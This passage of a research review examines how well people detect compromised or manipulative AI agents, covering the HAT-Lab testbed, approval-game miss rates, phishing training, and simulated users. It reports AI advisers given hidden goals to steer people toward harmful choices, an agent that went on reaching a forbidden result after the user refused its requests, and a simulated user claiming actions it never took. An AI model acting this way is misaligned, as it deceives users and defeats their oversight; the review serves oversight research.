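If nobody in a small group raises a false alarm, d′ can't be calculated directly, because the false-alarm rate is 0% and its z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number of reports and one to the number of trials. This works tolerably for groups but not for one person in a short session. For example, a participant who does one faulty task and two clean ones and reports nothing has a corrected hit rate of 25% and a corrected false-alarm rate of about 17%. This gives her a d′ of 0.29, although she has shown no ability to tell the tasks apart. When each participant does so few tasks, researchers should pool the answers of many participants.

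"Unsure" answers become useful once some trials use uncompromised agents. Researchers can then calculate d′ twice, first counting only "Yes" as a report and then counting "Unsure" as well. If people answer "Unsure" just as often about uncompromised agents as about compromised ones, those answers carry no information about attacks and shouldn't count as noticing.

Until someone runs the clean trials, HAT-Lab's stricter measure is safer to quote. People can easily find something odd in a sound agent's work, but they would hardly ever describe a specific attack that hadn't happened. False alarms are therefore less likely to inflate the 2.7% who identified the attack after the single notice than the 8.6% who noticed something.

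### When faults are rare

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), a blog post, reports on about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of a browser game. This is an unusually large sample for measuring both kinds of error. Players supervised an imaginary coding agent and had to approve or deny its commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

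Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They missed 35.0% of commands that reached outside the project, for example to read stored passwords. Three of the hardest commands to catch looked like routine project chores but ran a harmful script. Players approved these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. The script's contents were on the screen, in the history just above the approval prompt, so people probably didn't read them.

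Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused a command to delete old build files 45% of the time, and one that pointed the agent to an internal source of software packages 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. So around four in ten of the players who caught every threat did so partly by refusing many commands, and they would still have received a perfect score on HAT-Lab's measures.

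One command, which 46% of players approved, could not be scored. It displayed a settings file in which some programmers keep secret keys and others keep nothing sensitive, so whether approving it was a mistake depends on what each player keeps in that file.

The game's miss rate can't be carried over to ordinary work, as Wauters points out, because players knew it was a test and met threats constantly. At work, threats are rare. A practitioner in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* guesses that perhaps 99% of the AI-produced work that reviewers see is fine. The next table takes a reviewer who blocks 67% of threats and 20% of safe commands, and changes only how common the threats are:

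| Threats among 1,000 commands | Threats blocked | Safe commands blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 340 | 228 | 132 | 63% |
| 10 | 7 | 198 | 3% |

This reviewer's suspicions are usually right in the game. But if only 1% of commands were threats, about 97% of the reviewer's suspicions would be wrong, even with the same skill at spotting threats. Few people would keep blocking commands after so many false alarms.

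In signal detection theory, the best threshold for reporting a problem depends on how common problems are and how harmful each kind of error is. If both errors are equally harmful and 34% of commands are threats, a reviewer should block a command when the evidence is at least about twice as likely under an attack as without one. If only 1% are threats, the evidence has to be at least 99 times as likely. But if missing a threat does 50 times as much harm as blocking a safe command, the threshold at 1% drops to about two. A reviewer who becomes less ready to block commands as threats become rarer may therefore be behaving sensibly, even though they will miss a larger share of the threats.

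A testbed could reproduce this rarity by giving each person 20 short tasks and planting one fault near the end. With 303 people, that gives 303 faults and 5,757 clean tasks, and each participant sees a fault in only 5% of tasks. The tasks would have to take about a minute each, which suits checking fares or questionnaire scores much better than reviewing code. Simply making most sessions clean would work less well because it would produce too few faults. If 2% of HAT-Lab's 909 encounters had contained a fault, the study would have had about 18.

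### An adviser with a hidden goal

Researchers can also measure how the agent affected people's choices, without asking whether they noticed anything. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI adviser and randomly varied whose interests it served. Each person considered three situations, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, and the researchers designed one to be best and three to be harmful in different ways. One product, for example, was cheap at first but needed a subscription that would exceed the buyer's budget.

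Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral adviser was told to act in the user's interest. A second adviser had a hidden goal of earning points by steering the person towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three ran on GPT-4o.

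| Adviser | Moved to a harmful option (purchases) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional) | Moved to the best option (purchases) | Moved to the best option (emotional) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

In the neutral group, more than a quarter of people moved to a harmful purchase after talking to an adviser with no hidden goal, so manipulation explains only part of the 61.4% in the main result. The hidden goal raised the rate by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. The list of tactics added practically nothing to these rates.

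The first of these differences is somewhat uncertain because the paper's abstract gives the neutral rate for purchases as 35.8%, not 28.3%. The two rates correspond to 43 and 34 cases out of 120, so someone may have swapped the digits. The effect size that Sabour and colleagues report fits the lower figure. If the abstract is right, the difference is about 27 points.

Few participants voiced any suspicion. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about hidden motives, but some people raised them in their comments. In the purchase group, this was 13.2% of those with the second adviser, 28.9% of those with the third and nobody with the neutral one. These percentages fit 5 of 38 people, 11 of 38 and none of 40. With the neutral adviser treated as a clean trial, and after the correction for zeros, those counts give a d′ of about 1.2 for the second adviser and 1.7 for the third. The people who voiced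 suspicion were therefore suspicious of the right advisers, which can't be said of the 47 reports in HAT-Lab's largest group. The results also suggest that the tactics made the adviser's motives easier to detect while adding little to its influence.

The measure is limited because the purchases were hypothetical and participants rated the options instead of choosing one. Sabour and colleagues also gave the advisers each participant's personality scores, assuming that commercial systems could infer them. Participants also weren't really delegating the decision, because they had rated the options beforehand.

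A security study could avoid that last problem by dropping the first rating and comparing final choices between randomly assigned groups. In HAT-Lab's CV task, half the participants would work with the tampered CV and half with an untampered copy. The difference in how often the two groups chose that candidate would measure the attack's harm, regardless of what participants later said they had noticed.

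### Does finding a fault make people more careful?

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab for training, as a "security flight simulator" in which people learn from attacks that do no damage. As evidence, they report that over 90% of the participants who noticed a fault in the reminder and dialog groups said they would be more cautious in future. The paper's introduction attributes this result to "deceived users", but it comes from the minority who noticed a fault. These participants had also just answered questions that described the attacks, which made "yes" the obvious answer. The researchers did not observe whether the participants behaved differently afterwards.

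Research on phishing has tested later behaviour on a large scale, with discouraging results. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego healthcare organisation through eight months of simulated phishing emails. The organisation randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a phishing link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or about that email. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

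On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. The difference was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but careful people may be more likely to finish training.

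An earlier trial with 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues review, found no benefit and some signs of harm. A later study by the trial's researchers found a small improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing worked just as well, so the improvement may have come from the reminder rather than the lesson.

Other studies report more encouraging results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year. It reports that among those who fell for a simulated email, finishing the remedial training cut the chance of another unsafe action by 70% on average. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a South African field experiment in which 976 people reacted unsafely to a fake email in the first week but not in the second.

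Such improvements are hard to interpret without an untrained group. In Ho and colleagues' trial, a typical email fooled about 10% of people, so most of those who clicked one month would probably have passed the next month's test anyway. Click rates also depended heavily on the email. Among employees who had received no training, 31% clicked on a message about holiday policy and 1.6% on one about an Outlook password. A company that sent them in that order would see its click rate fall sharply even if its training had no effect.

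*Breaking Bad Email Habits* also describes a controlled experiment in which training did help. Among 355 students and staff at a university, those given mindfulness training were less susceptible to phishing than those given rule-based training or no training. HAT-Lab might also work better than a web page that people close after ten seconds, because its participants spend 20 to 25 minutes on the tasks and then learn what they missed.

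Researchers could test whether a HAT-Lab session helps people notice faults later by giving a random half of their participants a session with a full debriefing, and the other half the same tasks with agents that work properly. A month later, they would invite everyone to what looks like an unrelated study, with one planted fault among a series of clean tasks. They would need the clean tasks to tell whether trained people had become better at finding faults or just more likely to report problems, real or not.

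The size of such a study depends on the smallest improvement that would be worth having. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 8.6% to 20%, the study would need about 145 people in each half. Detecting an improvement of 1.7 percentage points, like the one in the phishing trial, would take more than 4,600 in each half.

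## What a simulated workplace can and cannot show

All of these measures depend on researchers knowing what the agent did wrong and when, which nobody records in an ordinary working week. In a simulated workplace, researchers have that record. They can also give everyone the same faulty answer, compare two warnings under equal conditions, and let an attack run its course without harming a real patient or job applicant. However, the participants lose nothing if they make a mistake, have never seen the inbox before and leave after 40 minutes.

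### How the differences affect detection

Low stakes probably make participants less careful than they would be at work, where missing a fault can lead to lost money or a lost job. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners respond when agents ask for permission, 31% of survey respondents said they were more careful with these requests at work than on personal projects. But high stakes don't always make people more careful. Of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven kinds of agent action, these 65 reported approving the action without close review more often than the other developers did.

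People at work also have to answer for what they hand over. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. One read every line of an agent's code because colleagues would rely on the developer to know exactly how it worked. A Prolific participant has no such colleagues, so detection should be lower in a testbed. But people in offices also share responsibility. Half of the 203 developers required an additional human review of high-risk changes, and a person who expects a second reviewer may check less. It is therefore unclear whether a testbed overstates or understates detection by a single user. It probably understates detection by a whole organisation, because it leaves out the second reviewer.

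Familiarity may make a fault easier or harder to catch, depending on the fault. People know their own customers and projects, so they may spot a wrong detail that would mean nothing to a stranger. But they are also used to their agent, and a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about its requests over time. A false statement about a regular client would probably be easier to catch at work than in a testbed, but a fault that users can find only by checking a tool they have trusted for months might be harder.

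A short session leaves out much of the tiredness and habit of real work, so participants probably notice more during a task than they would after a long day of approvals. It also ends before later events can reveal a fault, as when an employer interviews the candidate with the inflated CV. A testbed may therefore overstate how often people notice a fault immediately and understate how often they ever discover it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study captured a single moment, and propose following people inside organisations for weeks or months.

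Faults are also much more common in HAT-Lab than they are likely to be at work, which should make detection rates higher in the testbed than in a real workplace. The effect may be small, though, because participants who missed the first fault had no way of knowing how common faults were.

Nobody has measured how large these effects are, and several work in opposite directions. Researchers therefore can't convert HAT-Lab's 8.6% into a figure for real offices, or even say whether that figure would be higher or lower.

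### What realism ratings measure

Li and colleagues tried to get around this problem by asking participants, in a closing survey, how realistically the tasks reflected real-world use of agents. All 303 chose at least "moderately realistic", and 78.6% chose one of the top two answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the low detection rates reflect genuine susceptibility rather than an artificial set-up.

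The question was about the tasks, though, so the answers don't directly support a conclusion about how people behaved. A participant could find the CV task entirely realistic and still skim the files more readily than they would at work, because less is at stake.

Many participants were poorly placed to judge how realistic the tasks were. Most of those who wrote the medical report, for example, could only guess how closely the task resembled a clinician's work. Each participant also gave a single rating for all three tasks, so the rating might not reveal that one of them was unconvincing.

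The questionnaires on individual tasks had also described the manipulations to participants before they gave this rating, so some may have been rating how plausible the attacks were. The same form asked whether they would recommend the experiment as a way to raise awareness of AI safety, which hinted at how the researchers hoped people would see it.

Nobody chose either of the two lowest answers, which is also suspicious and suggests that the question was too easy to agree with. About 65 people chose the middle answer and 238 chose a higher one, so the ratings vary enough to compare how often the two groups noticed faults. A large difference could mean that the realism of the tasks affected the results. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison.

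It would be better to ask participants, before any disclosure, what they would have done differently in their own job. Some might say they would have asked a colleague or called the candidate's previous employer. Researchers could learn from these answers which checks the testbed had made impossible. But the answers would still be opinions about behaviour, and observing the same behaviour in both the testbed and the job is a stronger test.

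### The same phishing email in role-play and in real mailboxes

Hu and Wang (2018), in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, came close to such a test. They showed a phishing email to people playing a role and sent the same one to other people's own mailboxes. The email claimed that a message had been delayed and offered a link to the reason. In both settings, only some people saw a text warning with the email.

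In the role-play, 425 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played an employee called Pat Jones. They believed the study was about email habits. Each person saw screenshots of four legitimate emails and one of four phishing emails, and chose from a list what they would do with each email.

For the real test, Hu and Wang recruited another 488 people from the same marketplace, all users of Yahoo Mail. They answered questions about a first email and received payment, so they had reason to think the study was over. Ten days later, the researchers sent them the phishing email, posing as the marketplace's support team. The link led to a harmless server, and an invisible image in the message showed whether the person had opened it.

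| Real test | No warning | Warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| People recruited | 243 | 245 |
| People whose mail allowed tracking | 176 | 179 |
| Opened the phishing email | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Clicks as a share of those who opened it | 48.9% | 37.2% |
| Clicks as a share of those with tracking | 26.1% | 17.9% |

Without a warning, 44% of the role-players said they would click, compared with real click rates of 48.9% among people who opened the email and 26.1% among everyone with tracking. The role-play predicted the first rate well but looks much too pessimistic against the second. The real rates differ because almost half of the people with tracking never opened the email, whereas everyone in the role-play had to read it. Some of them may not have checked their mail, and others may have distrusted the subject line. HAT-Lab has a similar limitation, because it can't count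 people who would never have given the job to an agent.

The warning's effect is harder to compare. In the role-play, it reduced clicking on each of the four phishing emails by a statistically significant 12 to 38 percentage points. In real mailboxes, the reduction was 11.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Hu and Wang suggest that the warning had less effect there because people were caught off guard. This is plausible, since the role-players had to answer a question about each email, one at a time, which made the warning hard to overlook.

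However, the real test was too small to establish how much weaker the effect was. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points more clicking with the warning to 26 points less, which overlaps the range in the role-play. The warning also made role-players less likely to click in a legitimate email, so part of its effect was probably general caution.

Hu and Wang's results give some reason to doubt that comparisons between groups in a testbed are more reliable than the rates themselves, even though all the groups share the same artificial conditions. HAT-Lab's interrupting dialog raised noticing by 16 points over a single notice, and some of this advantage might disappear in a real office. The loss could be smaller than for an email warning, because a dialog that stops people's work is harder to overlook than a line of text.

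### What developers say they do

A testbed might catch a developer approving an agent's action without close review, but it couldn't show that this was a habit. Surveys can cover months of work on people's own projects. Of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 64 of these 105 (61%) also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

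The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of seven kinds of action. For any single kind, the share of all developers who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services. Approving requests quickly can be sensible if the agent works in a closed environment with nothing valuable in it.

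The survey also leaves open whether developers who review code carefully are more careful about approving actions. Among those who reviewed code less carefully, 67% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 19 percentage points lower among careful reviewers to 7 points higher. Developers who inspected an agent's exact code changes were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

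Self-reports can also change with the question. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. Researchers could find out which figure is closer to the truth by recording how people respond to an agent's permission requests in a testbed. They could include one harmful request among many routine ones and see who approves it.

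Interviews are better than simulated workplaces at uncovering problems that researchers hadn't thought to plant. One of Salerno and colleagues' 18 interviewees, a developer, had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but carried on with the work, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. This would make a good testbed scenario, because the user would have to notice that the agent had reached a forbidden result by another route.

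Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews also suggest that HAT-Lab leaves out much of the work of oversight. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the job with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards, but rarely watched the agent work. Many also split large jobs into pieces that were easier to check. HAT-Lab gives participants a ready-made agent, and Li and colleagues mention no way for participants to restrict it. In the email scenario, a rule against writing to strangers could have stopped the leak even if no one noticed the attack. A testbed without such controls may therefore make users look less protected than they are.

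But some of the developers' shortcuts would help an attacker. Some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a compromised agent could fake both. The interviews show that some experienced developers take these shortcuts, but only an experiment with a planted fault can measure how often the shortcuts lead people to accept a bad result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, so habits may differ elsewhere.

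### What usage records leave out

Companies that run agents can see what their users did instead of relying on what users remember. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that people using Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. That figure doesn't show whether users approve carelessly unless we also know how many requests deserved refusal. If 2% did, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, so users who approved 93% would be refusing too many requests. They could still be approving most of the harmful ones.

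Records of interruptions are similarly ambiguous. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, perhaps because they are watching for danger, but many interruptions are probably attempts to get the job done properly. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

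In a testbed, researchers know which requests were harmful, so they can tell a justified refusal from an unnecessary one. If a company published records of how many prompts its users typically see in an hour and how long each stays on the screen, researchers could make their experiments more realistic by matching that pace.

### A trial with real patients

Both Salerno and colleagues and Dhanorkar and colleagues studied software workers, who know more about agents than most people do. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 111 medical specialists and 2,069 patients with real appointments at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients, chosen at random, first described their symptoms to a chatbot, which wrote a report suggesting diagnoses and tests. The specialist read the report before seeing the patient.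 Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot without staff help and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it.

Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments without thinking for themselves. They trained a program on two-thirds of the notes from 876 consultations to recognise which patients had used the chatbot. On the remaining notes, it scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Tossing a coin would score about the same on this mix of notes. The researchers call this compelling evidence against the direct adoption of AI-generated content.

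The trial deliberately made it hard for the specialists to copy text into their notes, though, by having them read each report on the patient's phone. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. The result might be different in a hospital where the chatbot's text appeared directly in the patient's record.

The program could not detect whether the chatbot had changed a doctor's mind either, because a doctor who adopts a suggested diagnosis can still write it up in the usual way. Tao and colleagues also had experts compare the reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. So when specialists did write a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than nine times out of ten. The chatbot may have been right so often that the specialists reached the same conclusions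 independently, or they may have followed it.

Planted errors would help separate these explanations, but researchers can't give doctors false diagnoses for real patients. In the simulated consultations with family doctors in Madrid, researchers also recorded what the AI would have suggested when its advice was hidden from the doctors, so they could estimate its influence. A hospital trial could do the same without planting errors, by generating an AI report for every patient and hiding a random half of the reports from the specialists.

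The trial also showed how little time busy specialists spend on an AI's report, which no testbed could have discovered by itself. HAT-Lab participants had about seven or eight minutes for each task. To test whether such specialists would catch a false depression score, researchers should allow about 15 seconds for reading the report and three minutes for the consultation.

### Testing people with their own tools

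Hu and Wang's real test combined a natural setting with a known fault. Participants used their own mailboxes, but the researchers had written the email and built the warning into it. Researchers could do something similar with agents by asking developers to bring their everyday coding agent to a project in a closed environment, where the researchers know the location of the fault. The developers would keep their usual settings, such as automatic approval or rules forbidding certain commands.

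Researchers who used commercial agents would lose some control over what each person saw, because some agents would ignore the planted instructions. It would be safer to put the fault in something most agents would pass on to the user, such as false documentation for a software library. Researchers would also need their own record of the agent's actions, because these products may not provide a complete one.

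Tests in people's own accounts also need large samples. Hu and Wang recruited 488 people, but only 180 opened the phishing email. If the warning's true effect was the 11.7 percentage points they observed, they would have needed about 280 people in each group to open the email for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the same opening rate, they would have had to recruit about 1,500 people. They also point out that researchers can deceive each person only once in such a test, so they can't show the same person several versions.

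Hu and Wang ended their test at the click because tricking people into giving away their passwords would have raised serious ethical problems. A test that uses people's own accounts usually has to stop before any harm is done, whereas HAT-Lab could let its agent leak a fictional person's details and delete the evidence.

### Longer studies

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some had an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either other method. People mostly wrote rules that made the agent ask for approval, so they still had to decide when they were busiest, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions.

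A simulated day can reproduce repeated requests, but it can't show how habits form over weeks. To study this, researchers could ask 60 people to do five short email tasks every working day for four weeks, with one fault at a random point in each week. Only 4% of the tasks would contain a fault, but the study would still produce 240 encounters with faults. If the rate of noticing fell from 30% in the first week to 10% in the last, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

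Anyone who noticed the first fault would probably watch for the next, which could hide a decline in other people's vigilance. To address this, researchers could wait until the fourth week to give some participants their first fault. They would also need to report who dropped out, since the people who found the tasks tedious might be the least careful and the most likely to leave.

### Tests inside organisations

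Employers already send staff simulated phishing emails, as in the trial by Ho and colleagues, and could test their use of agents similarly. An office agent might summarise a training document and get one easily checked detail wrong, such as the name of a form. The fault has to be harmless even if everybody misses it, and the researchers should correct it soon afterwards. This rules out many of the faults that matter most, so a workplace test can only complement a testbed.

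Consent is easier to arrange for occasional tests over a year than for a single deceptive experiment. Staff could agree to the tests at the start of the year without learning when they would happen. Knowing about the tests would probably affect their behaviour less over several months than in a 40-minute session. Managers shouldn't receive individual results, or people might start reporting everything to protect themselves.

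More seriously, an employee might dismiss a real attack as another test. Reports should therefore go to the organisation's normal security team, which would treat each one as real until it had checked the list of planted faults. The researchers would also have to count reports about unaltered work, as they would in a testbed.

An organisation that ran both kinds of study could check whether performance in the testbed predicts performance at work. The same employees would complete a HAT-Lab session and then encounter several harmless test faults in their normal jobs over the following months. If the people who noticed more faults in the session also noticed more at work, a testbed could help identify who needs support, even if the two detection rates were very different. To avoid alerting staff, the researchers would have to delay the HAT-Lab debriefing until the workplace tests were over,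 and staff would have to agree to this in advance.

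## Replacing participants with simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of the human user. Researchers already use simulated users to test customer-service agents, and they have advantages for security research too. Li and colleagues spent about €6 per HAT-Lab participant for 40 minutes. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) spent between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation on the model that played the user. Simulated conversations can run overnight, and researchers can repeat them with one detail changed. A model can also start every conversation with no memory of the last, whereas a person who has been deceived once will be wary the next time. Researchers don't have to deceive anybody, so they need no cover story or debriefing.

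### Role, goal, private information and an ending

Much of the research on simulated users relies on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which one model plays the agent and another plays the customer. The agent has to follow a company's rules and change records in a database. A program then checks whether the database ends up as it should and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

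In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. The model playing the customer receives this goal, a role, and private information, such as an order number that the agent must ask for. In the version that Jain and Sandhu used, standing instructions also tell it to reveal information only when asked, invent nothing, and continue until it has met its goal. The two models take turns until the customer model ends the conversation. Some researchers add a limit, such as 30 messages from the user.

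A simulated user for HAT-Lab's travel task would play an office assistant who wants the cheaper ride, knows when the flight leaves and stops once the ride is booked. It's unclear what would make this user suspicious. If researchers instruct the simulated user to check prices carefully, they largely decide the result in advance. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) makes a similar criticism of simulated customers, who can't decline the goal because their instructions make them willing.

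Models also break their instructions. Jain and Sandhu ran the same agent with seven user models on 375 tasks, and its average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the user model had broken at least one rule. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. In one conversation, the user model wrote that it was turning off a phone's airplane mode but never did. A simulated assistant could likewise write that it had checked MetroHail's fare page without opening it, so a security study would have to rely on the log of its actions.

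### 31 simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. The tests covered 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran 31 user models on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

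The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models acting as users than with people. It was lower with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, and the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o playing the customer:

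| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one return task, a person gave a name and postcode in a short fragment, could not identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task where the agent looked up the wrong reservation, the person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and offered to go ahead with something else. As these examples illustrate, simulated users generally pushed back less than people did. However, the researchers counted expressions of frustration and changes of approach across all the user's messages, without checking whether they followed a mistake by the agent.

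The researchers combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more realistically by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

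The researchers kept human conversations only if GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role with reasonable effort and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. This weakness would matter more in a security study, because a similar filter in HAT-Lab could remove the inattentive people whose behaviour the study is meant to measure.

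### Users in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran two separate tests with GPT-4o as the agent. In the first, which involved no human participants, they changed only the model that played the customer across all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single success rate on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects the choice of user model.

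For the second test, the researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the groups, defined by country, dialect and age, had about 40 people. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from no successes to five in the agent's five runs with a simulated user.

The overall success rates were fairly close, at 50.0% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans, but the gaps were larger at some difficulty levels. At the hardest level, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans and never with simulated users. At the level where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. The gap at the hardest level is partly an artefact of how the researchers chose the tasks. The agent may fail a task five times in a row through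 bad luck, so it would probably do better on a second try even with the same simulated user. Luck explains the gap at the 60% level less convincingly, because the simulated rate there was already below the average for all retail tasks.

The mismatch also varied between groups. Averaged over the difficulty levels, success rates with simulated users were off by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that represents one group of employees well could therefore mislead researchers about another.

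Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. With simulated users, the agent alone was responsible about half the time and the user 40% of the time. With people, the agent was responsible about a quarter of the time and the user 62%. Real users more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it.

### Would a simulated user notice an attack?

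Both comparisons used customer-service tasks without an attacker, so applying their results to security requires some inference. An overly helpful simulated user makes the agent's job easier in those tasks. HAT-Lab measures the user's own suspicion or inattention, so the same bias would directly distort its findings. A simulated user who rarely pushes back would probably accept MetroHail's inflated fare more readily than a person would.

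Other differences could make simulated users too vigilant. A person may skim a report or never open the patient's questionnaire, but researchers usually put the relevant material directly in the model's input. A capable model that received both the nine answers and the false score of 21 might well spot the contradiction. Models can also have trouble playing someone who knows less than they do. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) tried Claude and GPT-5 as non-experts, but neither would answer "don't know" when the role required it. These biases could differ between scenarios, so no single correction would convert the rate at which simulated users notice problems into a human rate.

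The closest evidence from security research also shows excessive caution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turned 15 studies of people into 30 tests and gave them to 12 models. Average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. The 11 tests of behaviour had a median score of 51.5, close to the 50 that a simulation would score if the experimental change had no effect. In one test, the human participants had disclosed more when a website linked to its privacy policy, but simulated users whose roles described their general attitude to privacy gave false information almost every time, with or without the link. None of the 30 tests measured whether someone notices an attack.

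*Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) found a related problem when modelling how people judge phishing emails. With enough data, its models generally predicted correct decisions better than mistakes, which are mainly what security researchers need to predict.

Choosing a simulator with a high realism score may not solve this. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users to test whether existing measures of realism would detect them. Of four sets of measures, the best two detected six faults, and the index adapted from the comparison with 451 people detected none. Some measures gave higher scores to simulated users told to approve broken work, as a careless overseer would. The researchers' own set detected all ten faults, but when only half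 of a simulated group had instructions to approve broken work, the set's measures of group behaviour could not distinguish that group from an unaltered one.

### OpenDeception's model of trust

*OpenDeception* contains 50 scenarios based on real-world deception. It uses one model, IntentNet, to look for deceptive intent in the AI's reasoning and another, TrustNet, to estimate the user's susceptibility from the conversation itself. The researchers had too few real examples of risky conversations, so they used language models with assigned roles and goals to write more conversations. They trained TrustNet on controlled pairs of responses, a method called contrastive learning, because they considered numerical trust ratings unreliable.

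To compare TrustNet's estimates with people's behaviour, researchers would need conversations in which they had measured how much real users trusted the AI or acted on its advice. The paper's abstract reports no such comparison. It describes a case study, adapted from a documented suicide linked to an AI system, in which the two models together could trigger a warning before trust reached a critical level. One case chosen because it ended in suicide can't show how often TrustNet would raise false alarms or miss other vulnerable users. If the models that wrote the training conversations were as cooperative as the simulated customers in τ-bench, TrustNet may have learned how models portray trust rather than how people show it.

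### Repeating published experiments

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated participants more broadly by rebuilding 12 well-known experiments in psychology and economics. They ran ten models under four conditions: no role, an instruction to act as a human participant, a demographic profile, and a profile with a life story. Each simulation had as many participants as the original experiment, and the researchers analysed the answers with the original statistical tests.

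Their first score estimates whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. In its simplest form:

*agreement = p(human) × p(simulated) + [1 − p(human)] × [1 − p(simulated)]*

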